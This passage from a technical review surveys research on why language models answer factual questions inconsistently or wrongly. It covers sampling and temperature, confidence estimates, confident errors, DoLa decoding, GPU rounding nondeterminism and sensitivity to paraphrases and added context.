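For Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, the check removed about two thirds of the errors. It removed only a third of Claude's, probably because Claude had already declined to answer about 33% of the questions and so had fewer guesses left to remove. The check also discarded between 3 and 13 correct answers per 100 questions, because the second answer differed from a correct first one. That lowers accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check even though it removes more errors than correct answers.

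In these results, most errors by three of the four models were inconsistent, whereas most of ChatGPT's errors on the 719 hypotheses recurred in all ten runs. The type of question is a likely reason for the difference. Two wrong guesses always match on a true-or-false question, because it has only one wrong answer, but they rarely match when a question asks for a name or a date.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar pattern in agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with tools. The agents could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions over its ten runs on a question, its answers were right 82–87% of the time. When it used four or more, they were right 41–65% of the time. Part of this gap arises because hard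 questions cause both more errors and more varied sequences of actions. After a statistical correction for difficulty, the link between consistency and correctness held for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was consistently right on most questions anyway.

Inconsistent answers to the same question are good evidence that the answers are unreliable, but weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. A model that has stored a fact but recalls it in only six runs out of ten will also give inconsistent answers.

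### Asking a model how sure it is

Asking the model for its confidence takes less compute. In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Models could also judge their own answers to some extent, and learn to predict whether they would answer a question correctly.

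Later results are less encouraging. Mehta asked three models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run, then compared how well these ratings and agreement between runs identified failures. Each comparison paired a question the model got wrong with one it got right. Agreement between runs correctly identified the question with the wrong answer in 65–74% of pairs. Stated confidence did so in 48–55%, about the same as chance, and adding it to the agreement signal didn't help.

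The *Nature* study tested models' confidence by letting them abstain. The instructions specified the credit for abstaining, so a model that could judge its chance of being right could have answered only when answering was likely to score better than abstaining. The models abstained more often when the stakes were higher, but at stakes equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four had negative average scores and would have done better by never answering.

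Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, separate two abilities that such a test combines: holding back on questions the model probably can't answer, and giving a confidence that matches accuracy when it does answer. Their 3,000 questions concern invented entities, events after a model's training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, 14 models scored between 0.31 and 0.81 with reasoning turned off. Models that held back more were not reliably better calibrated, although 14 models are too few to rule out a link. The scale also partly rewards a model for knowing less, because a model that gives a correct, unhedged answer to one of the obscure questions is marked down for lack of restraint.

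### When a model is certain and wrong

Both kinds of test miss errors that a model makes with certainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors on trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, both with greedy decoding and with sampling. They put a short preamble in front of each question and selected the cases in which greedy decoding now gave a wrong answer. In one preamble, a child asks for help with a school project, and in the other, two students take a test.

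The three measures of certainty were the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the certainty threshold was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones, yet between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above it. The models were older and fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, but the largest made its errors with at least as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version of the same model. Instruction tuning increased the models' certainty in their errors. With the child preamble, about 20% of the base version of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors were above 0.9.

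The errors made with certainty also tended to recur on the same questions, more often than noise would explain. Of the trivia questions on which Llama made such an error with at least one of the two preambles, 27% produced one with both. The overlap was under 4% for random groups of its errors of the same size.

The preamble about the students makes the errors harder to interpret because it contains spelling mistakes, states that the students need only half the marks, and recommends guessing over leaving a blank. A model that continues this text may be imitating a mediocre student. Some errors also appeared with the child preamble, which has no such cues.

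Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extend this in *HACK* to classify all factual errors by knowledge and certainty. The table uses their terms.

| | Model is certain | Model is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To check that the two rows differ, researchers used steering, which changes a model's hidden states in a direction meant to make its answers more factual. Steering can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have. It corrected up to 22% of the errors where the model had the fact and under 8% of those where it didn't. This difference supports the classification, although steering left most errors in both rows uncorrected. The researchers report that models made errors with certainty despite having the knowledge at rates of 9–43%, and that methods which reduce errors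 on average often fail on these.

Inconsistent answers belong in the right-hand column, where the model may or may not have the fact. To fill in the rows, the method classifies a model as having a fact if it consistently answers direct questions about it correctly, and as lacking the fact if it consistently fails. A question the model gets right half the time fits neither definition, so the classification is least informative about questions with inconsistent answers.

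Mehta's agents made consistent errors too. On hard questions, a model took nearly the same steps every time in 61 cases, and 52 of those were marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 were grading mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul", which leaves roughly 36 real errors. But a question only counted as hard if the four models averaged under 40% on it, so a high error rate was partly guaranteed. When Mehta regraded the answers by how many words they shared with the answer key, consistent runs were right more often than inconsistent ones even on hard questions, by 9 to 16 points.

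Repeating a question exposes a smaller share of a model's errors when the model is more consistent. In Mehta's test, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were consistent, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, whose behavior varied most.

### Known facts that a model fails to apply

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) put less weight on missing facts than Kalai and colleagues do. They propose that a model often has the relevant facts but follows an association that was more common in its training data. In one of their tests, a paragraph describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, and a final fact rules one of them out. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models named the wrong person in 2.5% to 37% of their answers. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

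A second test uses 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option is physically or practically impossible. Gemini got 3.6% wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%. Each question contained all the information needed to rule out the impossible option, so the errors probably don't come from gaps in the models' stored facts.

The mathematical account is less convincing than the tests. It assumes that, once a prompt has presented two candidates, nothing else in the prompt changes the model's preference between them. A model that ignores the deciding clue will follow whichever association was more common, so the account assumes most of what it concludes. But if it is right, a strong association should produce the same wrong answer in most runs, and checking for disagreement between runs would miss it.

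## How much of the variation comes from sampling, and why does some remain at temperature zero?

When a model doesn't give one answer a much higher probability than the others, random token sampling determines which answer a user gets. Answers still vary at temperature zero, even though decoding no longer involves random sampling.

### From scores to probabilities

Softmax is the formula that turns token scores into probabilities. With s as a token's score and T as the temperature, it gives

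P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and only three tokens have a real chance: Canberra with a score of 2.0, Sydney with 1.5 and Melbourne with 0. At temperature 1, Canberra gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48 + 1), or 57%, Sydney 35% and Melbourne 8%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles every score going into the formula, and Canberra rises to 72%. As T approaches zero, Canberra approaches 100%. The formula doesn't work at exactly zero, so software switches to greedy decoding.

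Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, Canberra and Sydney together reach 92%, so nucleus sampling drops Melbourne, and Canberra's share rises to 62%. Top-k with k = 2 does the same here. Nucleus sampling keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few of them and more when it is spread out, while top-k always keeps k.

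All these settings favor the tokens with the highest scores, whether or not they are correct. If the model gives Sydney a score of 2.0 and Canberra 1.5, sampling at temperature 1 picks Canberra, the correct answer, 35% of the time, and greedy decoding never does.

| Temperature | Right if Canberra scores highest | Right if Sydney scores highest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 46% |
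| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 49% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Lowering the temperature removes variation but not error. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, going from temperature 1 to greedy decoding would make the model give the same answer to each question every time, but would raise accuracy by only four points.

### Why greedy decoding can miss the model's preferred answer

The best token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable answer as a whole. Suppose the model answers just "Canberra" with probability 0.4 and starts with "The capital is" with probability 0.6. After "The capital is", it gives Sydney 0.5, Canberra 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1. (The example treats the opening phrase as a single token.)

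| Complete answer | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.40 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| The capital is Melbourne | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |

Greedy decoding starts with "The capital is", the more probable opening (0.6 versus 0.4), and then continues with Sydney. It is wrong every time, while sampling at temperature 1 is right 64% of the time.

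A search for the most probable complete answer would find "Canberra" in this case, but it can fail too. Suppose the model divides the 0.4 equally between "Canberra" and "Canberra, of course". Each has a probability of 0.2, so "The capital is Sydney" becomes the most probable text, although the model still gives Canberra 64% in total. An answer with many wordings can lose to a less probable answer with only one. Taking the majority answer from many samples avoids this problem because it counts different wordings of the same answer together.

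### How much decoding affects accuracy

Early research found that sampling made text much less accurate. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had base models of up to 530 billion parameters continue a sentence. They measured the share of names in the continuation that were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. When the sentence was true, the largest model's share was 33% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and 21% with greedy decoding.

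But greedy decoding also made the text repetitive. Given a sentence about lung cancer, the largest model wrote that more than 228,000 people would be diagnosed that year, and then kept repeating that sentence. Repetitive text introduces few new names, which may explain part of the lower error rate. Greedy decoding also left some errors that were not due to chance. For example, the model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, but Nicholas Sparks wrote it.

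Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, when fewer words can keep it true. Almost anything can follow "Samuel Witwer's", but very little can truthfully follow "Samuel Witwer's father is a". Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers p with each token:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here, t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a lower limit. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the value falls from 0.9 for the first token to 0.59 for the fifth, reaches the limit at the twelfth, and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence starts. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this reduced the error rate from 52% to 42%. Greedy decoding had an error rate of 40% but produced much more repetition.

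Tests with short, definite answers gave a different result. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models a 100-question multiple-choice exam, with ten attempts per question at each temperature from 0 to 1. Temperature had no statistically significant effect on any model's accuracy. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question exam, with the same overall result. At temperatures above 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the 100-question exam fell quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, where its text was incoherent. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) also found no clear effect on multiple-choice questions at ordinary temperatures, but much worse performance in mathematics and programming at 1.5.

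If temperature helps on some questions and hurts on others, average accuracy should stay flat. Renze and Guven saw this in two parts of the larger exam, where GPT-3.5's accuracy on individual questions changed significantly with temperature but the average hardly moved. At temperature zero, the model tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or in none, and at higher temperatures its answers were more mixed. But most questions in the study had an accuracy near 0 or 1, so temperature had little effect on them.

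Later results fit this explanation. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy fell with rising temperature in every model and dataset, in some cases by more than 60% for small Llama models. But it tested only questions the model had already answered correctly. The right answer to such questions usually has the highest score, as in the Canberra column of the table, so more randomness mostly lowers accuracy.

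*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which didn't select questions this way, asked four recent open models 1,094 questions about little-known facts at temperatures 0 and 1. The share of complete answers differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between the two temperatures. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the difference was two questions. The study's statistical test compares how many questions switched from right to wrong with how many switched the other way, so it can't detect switches that cancel out.

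The largest of these experiments, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents, with eight runs at each of four temperatures. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. With the shortest documents, the typical gap between the best and worst temperature was about two points, although it reached nearly eight for Llama 3.1 405B. The best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

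Roig also asked about people and things that were not in the documents, and reports that higher temperatures reduced invented answers for most models. The evidence for this is weak. A higher temperature did best in 53% of combinations, but three of the four settings were higher temperatures. If temperature made no difference and all four settings were equally noisy, one of those three would do best 75% of the time. That 75% could fall to nearer 50% if eight almost identical runs at temperature zero made that average noisier than the others, but even then 53% would not be evidence of an advantage.

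The evidence on endless repetition is stronger. With long documents, some models got stuck and generated text until they reached the length limit. Almost all of them did this most often at temperature zero, and one did it 48 times as often there as at temperature 1. A small amount of randomness can get a model out of a loop that greedy decoding would continue.

### DoLa, an attempt to bring out stored facts

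Temperature can't change which token has the highest score, so some researchers have tried to change the scores using information from the model's layers. The best-known method is DoLa (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which is based on the idea that later layers add factual knowledge to a guess that earlier layers have already made.

Their example is the capital of Washington state. Seattle, the largest city, has a high probability in every layer of the model, while the probability of Olympia, the right answer, rises only in the later ones. To see this, DoLa applies the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into token probabilities, to an earlier layer as well. It then scores each token by how much its probability has grown:

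DoLa score = log(probability in final layer / probability in earlier layer)

Suppose Seattle's probability rises from 0.45 at an earlier layer to 0.50 at the final layer, while Olympia's rises from 0.05 to 0.30. Greedy decoding picks Seattle. DoLa scores tokens by how much their probability grew, by a factor of 1.1 for Seattle and 6 for Olympia, so after softmax it gives Olympia 84%. For each token it generates, DoLa uses the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. It also excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability, because otherwise a nonsensical token could be chosen after growing from almost nothing to slightly more.

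Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models from 2023, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. This seemed to show that the models had stored many facts that ordinary decoding did not bring out.

The method has not transferred well to other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models and found a flaw in the original scoring. Chuang and colleagues had used the DoLa scores as log-probabilities without first applying softmax, which can favor answers of a particular length. In the smallest LLaMA model, DoLa had appeared to raise the share of probability on correct answers from 41% to 64%, but with the scoring corrected, the share rose only to 52%. Outside the first LLaMA generation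 and Pythia, another early model, DoLa improved results very little, and in Qwen 2 72B the share fell from 63% to 46%.

Da Silva and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers both started low and began to rise at the same layer. Comparing them with an earlier layer therefore does little to show which answer is right. They did not repeat the open-ended tests, so the original gains on those tests may still hold for LLaMA. But *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), which tries other ways of choosing the layers, also reports that such methods help some models and make Gemma-2-2B worse. The experiments with probes suggest that a hidden state may contain information about the right answer, but there may be no simple decoding rule that extracts it from every model.

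### Why temperature zero doesn't give the same text every time

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding when it is added to the huge number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) adds the same eight numbers in many random orders and gets 102 different totals.

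Horace He argues that the timing of cores in graphics processors (GPUs) is mostly not why language models' outputs vary. GPUs divide work among many cores, and a common explanation is that if the cores finish in a different order each time, numbers are also added in a different order, which can change how the result is rounded. But the operations a model normally uses to compute its next token do not depend on which core finishes first. When Horace He multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

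The order depends instead on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. If the batch is large, the software can give each core complete sums to calculate. If the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, spread the parts over several cores and then add the partial results. The numbers are the same, but grouping them differently changes the rounding.

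A server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will produce the same outputs twice. But a user who repeats a question can't control how many other people are using the server. The size of the batch can change the scores just enough to put a different token first, though the content of the other requests has no effect.

To measure the effect, Horace He gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and it produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so texts can differ without disagreeing on the facts. But once two texts differ by one token, the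 model is continuing different text, and everything after that token can differ.

The remedy is to make the order of additions independent of the batch size, which He calls batch invariance. This requires rewriting three operations that involve long sums: normalization (which rescales the hidden states), matrix multiplication, and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). For matrix multiplication, the software divides the work the same way for every batch size, which reduces speed by about 20%. For attention, it splits each sum into parts of a fixed size and lets the number of parts vary. For example, it always splits a sum over 1,000 items into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

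With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new code, which he had not fully optimized, took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, had adopted and extended the approach.

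Other remedies are in development. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation for the problem but uses a different method to produce identical outputs, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tests whether further training can make a model less sensitive to batch size. None of these methods is meant to make answers more accurate. If rounding used to decide between a right and a wrong token, a deterministic server picks the same token every time, even if it is the wrong one.

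### How often rounding changes an answer

Rounding can change a greedy answer only where two tokens are nearly tied, but one changed token can alter all the text that follows. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The shift is this large because many models use BF16, a compact number format with only two to three significant decimal digits, and small errors accumulate through the layers.

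In one experiment, four models ran with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a 2024 mathematics contest, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three of the 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point, or five problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, varied by less than two points on the contest. Reasoning models write far more tokens, and the two most probable next tokens are often almost equally likely, so runs of the same model have many more chances to diverge.

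With FP32, which keeps about seven significant digits, the variation almost disappeared. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in the compact format but calculating in FP32. The format alone can also change the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small model reproduced its own text exactly within each of two 16-bit formats, but often produced different text when switched from one to the other.

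On commercial services, answers can vary considerably even at temperature zero, which is supposed to switch sampling off. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draw). Accuracy on the same set differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only 50 of 100 college mathematics questions. It was right at least once on 88 questions and right every time on 44, so p was between 0 and 1 for the 44 questions it got right in some runs but not others.

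GPT-4o is an old model, and some of these changes may come from the program that extracted the answers from its text, which relied partly on fixed patterns. The results also varied greatly by task. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time to 99.6% of the questions in a set about whether a path returns to its starting point. Longer outputs were generally less stable, as Yuan and colleagues also found. Atil and colleagues could not inspect the commercial servers, but when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual optimizations for speed, its output was the same every time. This fits He's explanation, which was published a year later.

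Across a large test, these differences mostly average out. Roig ran the same models at temperature zero on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and found that overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point for seven models. But when asked about things that were not in the documents, Qwen3-235B invented answers to 24.0% of the questions on one Nvidia server and 21.6% on another of the same type.

When temperature is above zero, rounding matters less to any single answer, because sampling already picks two nearly tied tokens about equally often. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, rounding lowered the probability of "know" from 49.75% to 46.64%. That changes which token is chosen at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it only makes "know" about three percentage points less likely to be drawn. Sampling can also pick a token well behind the leader, which greedy decoding never does. For a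 chatbot that samples at an ordinary temperature, sampling therefore probably causes much more variation than rounding. Rounding still shifts the probabilities, though, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that this may affect sampled answers too.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that variation from sampling and variation from rounding need different remedies. A fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable, and batch-invariant software makes the rounding repeatable, so identical sampled answers require both.

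### What else changes in a chatbot

People who use a chatbot usually can't set either, and some models don't offer the choice even to programmers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 on the same task, because the model doesn't let users set the temperature. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

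As with the chatbots that Full Fact questioned every day, p itself can change when a web search finds different pages or the company replaces the model. It can also change when the company revises the hidden instructions that the model receives with the question, which may include the date or details about the user. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed would not prevent these changes.

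Updates to the software that runs a model may also matter. With the shortest documents, DeepSeek V3.1 invented answers to 14.4% of Roig's questions about missing items on AMD servers and to 6.4% on Nvidia servers, both at temperature zero. Roig suspects the hardware was not the cause, because the two groups ran versions of the same serving software that were about two months apart.

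## Why can a change of wording or context turn a correct answer into a wrong one?

With greedy decoding and batch-invariant software, a model always gives the same answer to the same text, but it can give different answers to two questions with the same meaning. The model computes a hidden state for each token from that token and the ones before it, and predicts the first token of its answer from the last hidden state of the prompt. Two wordings contain different tokens in different positions, so they lead to different hidden states. Training tends to make these states similar, but not identical, since questions with the same meaning usually have the same answer.

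Suppose a model scores Canberra 2.0 and Sydney 1.9 when asked "What is the capital of Australia?", but Canberra 1.9 and Sydney 2.0 when asked "Which city is Australia's capital?" If these are the only options, sampling at temperature 1 is right 52% of the time with the first wording and 48% with the second, a difference too small for users to notice. Greedy decoding, which always picks the option with the higher score, is always right with the first wording and always wrong with the second.

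A change of wording can also have a much larger effect. If most of the training text expressed a fact in one way, the model may retrieve the fact when a question resembles that text but fail to when the question is worded differently. Text before or after the question also changes the model's hidden states, even if it is irrelevant to the answer.

### Right six times, then wrong

To show that a change of context caused an error, researchers must first show that the model can answer the question correctly without the change. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) call their method WACK, for "wrong answers despite having correct knowledge". They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

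The researchers gave each model three worked examples and then had it answer a question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as having the fact if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong. This excludes questions that get inconsistent answers to the same prompt, as does their later classification of errors.

The researchers then took the questions that a model had answered correctly six times and changed the text in front of them. One version was a request for factual and precise answers. Another was a request for help with "very hard" questions, written in the style of an invented person, such as a member of some profession. The third was the preamble about two students taking a test, which Simhi and colleagues used again in their 2025 study of errors made with certainty. The fourth was a set of three other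 questions with false answers, such as that H is the symbol for helium.

| Text before the question | Turned wrong, TriviaQA | Turned wrong, Natural Questions | Errors repaired by an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for factual answers | 4–5% | 8–12% | 17–34% |
| Request from an invented person | 4–6% | 9–13% | 21–35% |
| Two students taking a test | 4–6% | 9–14% | 17–28% |
| Three false answers | 11–18% | 16–24% | 9–51% |

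Even a request for factual answers turned 4–12% of the answers wrong, depending on which of the three models was tested. With that request in the prompt, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

Some of these errors may have causes other than the added text. The first three versions included one worked example instead of three, which may have made the task less clear. An answer also had to match the expected one exactly within five tokens, so a model that began a full sentence could run out of tokens before reaching the right name.

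Faulty questions are a less likely explanation, because they should have caused errors in all three models. The models mostly had the same facts. For any two models, the questions both got right six times made up 60–80% of the questions at least one got right six times. But the two models' errors on these shared facts overlapped by only 10–36%, so a given preamble didn't cause errors on the same questions in every model.

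The researchers added an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise", regardless of any issues in the text (last column of the table). This fixed 9–51% of the errors on questions a model had previously got right six times, but only about 1–3% of the errors on questions it had never got right. Like the later results with steering, this is good evidence that the two groups of errors differ.

The result is weaker evidence that the instruction itself works. The instruction is almost the same as the request for factual answers that had produced the errors in the first row, yet adding it there still corrected 17–34% of them. If a model answered a question correctly six times and then wrongly once, it will probably answer correctly on many further versions of the prompt, regardless of their wording. Simhi and colleagues report that other instructions worked just as well.

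Their probes suggest that part of the failure happens before the model starts to answer. A probe trained on a model's own errors could predict to some extent, using only the hidden state at the end of the question, whether the three false answers would lead the model to answer incorrectly.

### Same score, different answers

Simhi and colleagues changed the text around a question and counted only the answers that went from right to wrong. Rewording the question itself and counting changes in both directions shows more of how wording affects answers. Elazar and colleagues introduced this kind of measurement for factual knowledge in 2021 and found that language models often answered paraphrased questions inconsistently.

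In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, on paraphrased questions. They took factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each one several times with a different structure or tone. They discarded a paraphrase if it shared 80% or more of its words with the original, if GPT-4.1-mini judged that its meaning had changed, or if a second model classified the two questions as not implying each other. All the models answered with greedy decoding.

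These results are for GPT-4.1. The majority answer is the most common verdict across all wordings of a question. The possible verdicts are right, wrong and, on the two factual sets only, not attempted.

| Questions | Original wording right | Majority right | Majority differs from original | Right on every wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 58.5% |
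| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 84.6% |

On SimpleQA the two accuracies are almost equal, but some of the questions answered correctly are different. GPT-4.1 got roughly 398 questions right in the original wording. Using the majority answer instead made about 45 of those (11.3%) wrong and about 46 of the other 642 (7.2%) right. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show just the net gain of a tenth of a point.

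Only some of the changes involve a correct answer. Qwen3 1.7B's verdict changed on 23.1% of the TruthfulQA questions, one of the highest rates in the study. Judging by its flip rates, only about half of these changes were to or from a correct answer, and the rest were between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, the same model got about 1% of the questions right, so almost none of its changes there involved a correct answer.

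The last column of the table also needs some caution. Human annotators and the automatic checks agreed on 92.4% of the GSM8K paraphrases they compared, so up to 7.6% of the paraphrases may not have asked quite the same thing. With about eight paraphrases per question, about half of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase if 7.6% were faulty and spread at random, although a faulty paraphrase might not change the answer. GPT-4.1 could therefore get at least one wording wrong on many problems without being sensitive to wording at all.

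Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of problems on which the majority differed from the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama 3 8B it hardly changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. Their conclusion that the findings hold up under stricter checks is clearly true for the weaker models, but for the strongest ones a third to a half of the effect disappeared.

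They also argue that a model has the relevant knowledge if it gets at least one wording right, because a random guess would rarely be correct. But as with repeated sampling, one success in several tries may be a lucky guess, especially if the model has narrowed the options to two or three.

They tried to recover this knowledge by having models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven models then got more questions right. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers also rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Most of the change came from the model guessing where it had previously declined to answer.

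### One irrelevant word

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller change that left the question itself intact: adding one word to the end. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting. Seven models were tested on 900 questions on science, arithmetic and academic subjects, and had to answer each with a single token under greedy decoding.

A random word lowered accuracy in all seven models, significantly in six. GPT-5-nano fell from 64.7% to 60.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1% to 45.9% and Gemma 2 2B from 24.4% to 15.7%. Polite words lowered accuracy in five models. In four of the seven, accuracy tended to fall further as the words became more offensive. But in most models a random word lowered accuracy more than a mild insult did, so tone can't be the main cause.

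Limiting answers to one token makes the models look more fragile than they are in normal use. When they could answer freely, a random word lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy only from 76.2% to 74.6% and Gemini's from 79.4% to 77.7%, and the drop was significant in only two of the seven models. GPT-5-nano lost about 4% of its correct answers when a highly offensive word came at the end of the question, but almost none when it came at the beginning, possibly because a word at the end comes just before the only token the model is allowed to write. Other models didn't follow this pattern, and Qwen2.5 7B did worse when the word came first.

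Shimgekar and colleagues traced how internal features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts, contributed to the answer in three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They compared the quarter of features whose activity varied most between the different added words (the variable features) with the quarter that varied least (the stable features). On the science questions, a random word raised the average activity of the variable features by 155% and their influence on the answer by 55%. The activity of the stable features fell by 32%, but this drop wasn't statistically significant.

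The researchers suggest that the extra word may divert computation from the features that solve the task. The evidence for this is weak. Because they sorted the features by how much their activity varied, the variable ones were bound to react more. The features that reacted most strongly to particular words often just detected those words, such as one that detected "banana". The features' influence is a better test because it wasn't used to sort them, but on the academic questions a random word reduced the influence of the variable features by 19%. The researchers also didn't switch these features off to see whether the right answers came back.

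### Paraphrases trained to cause errors

Searching for wordings that cause wrong answers finds many more failures than ordinary rewording does. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases. They rewarded it when a paraphrase kept the question's meaning, differed from its other attempts and led another small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to answer wrongly. They then tested the paraphrases on other models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording.

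On SimpleQuestions, a set of questions about single facts, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 answer 9.9% of the questions wrongly. With five paraphrases of each question, at least one led to a wrong answer for 26% of the questions. The corresponding figures were 40% and 51% for DeepSeek-V3, and 40% and 87% for Qwen2.5 3B. GPT-5 is from 2025 and no longer among the strongest models, but it was already much more robust to paraphrasing than the other two.

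If every question had been equally sensitive to rewording, with a 9.9% failure rate per paraphrase, about 41% of the questions would have had at least one failure across five paraphrases (1 − 0.901⁵). The actual figure was 26%, so the failures were concentrated on certain questions, while others were answered correctly under almost any rewording.

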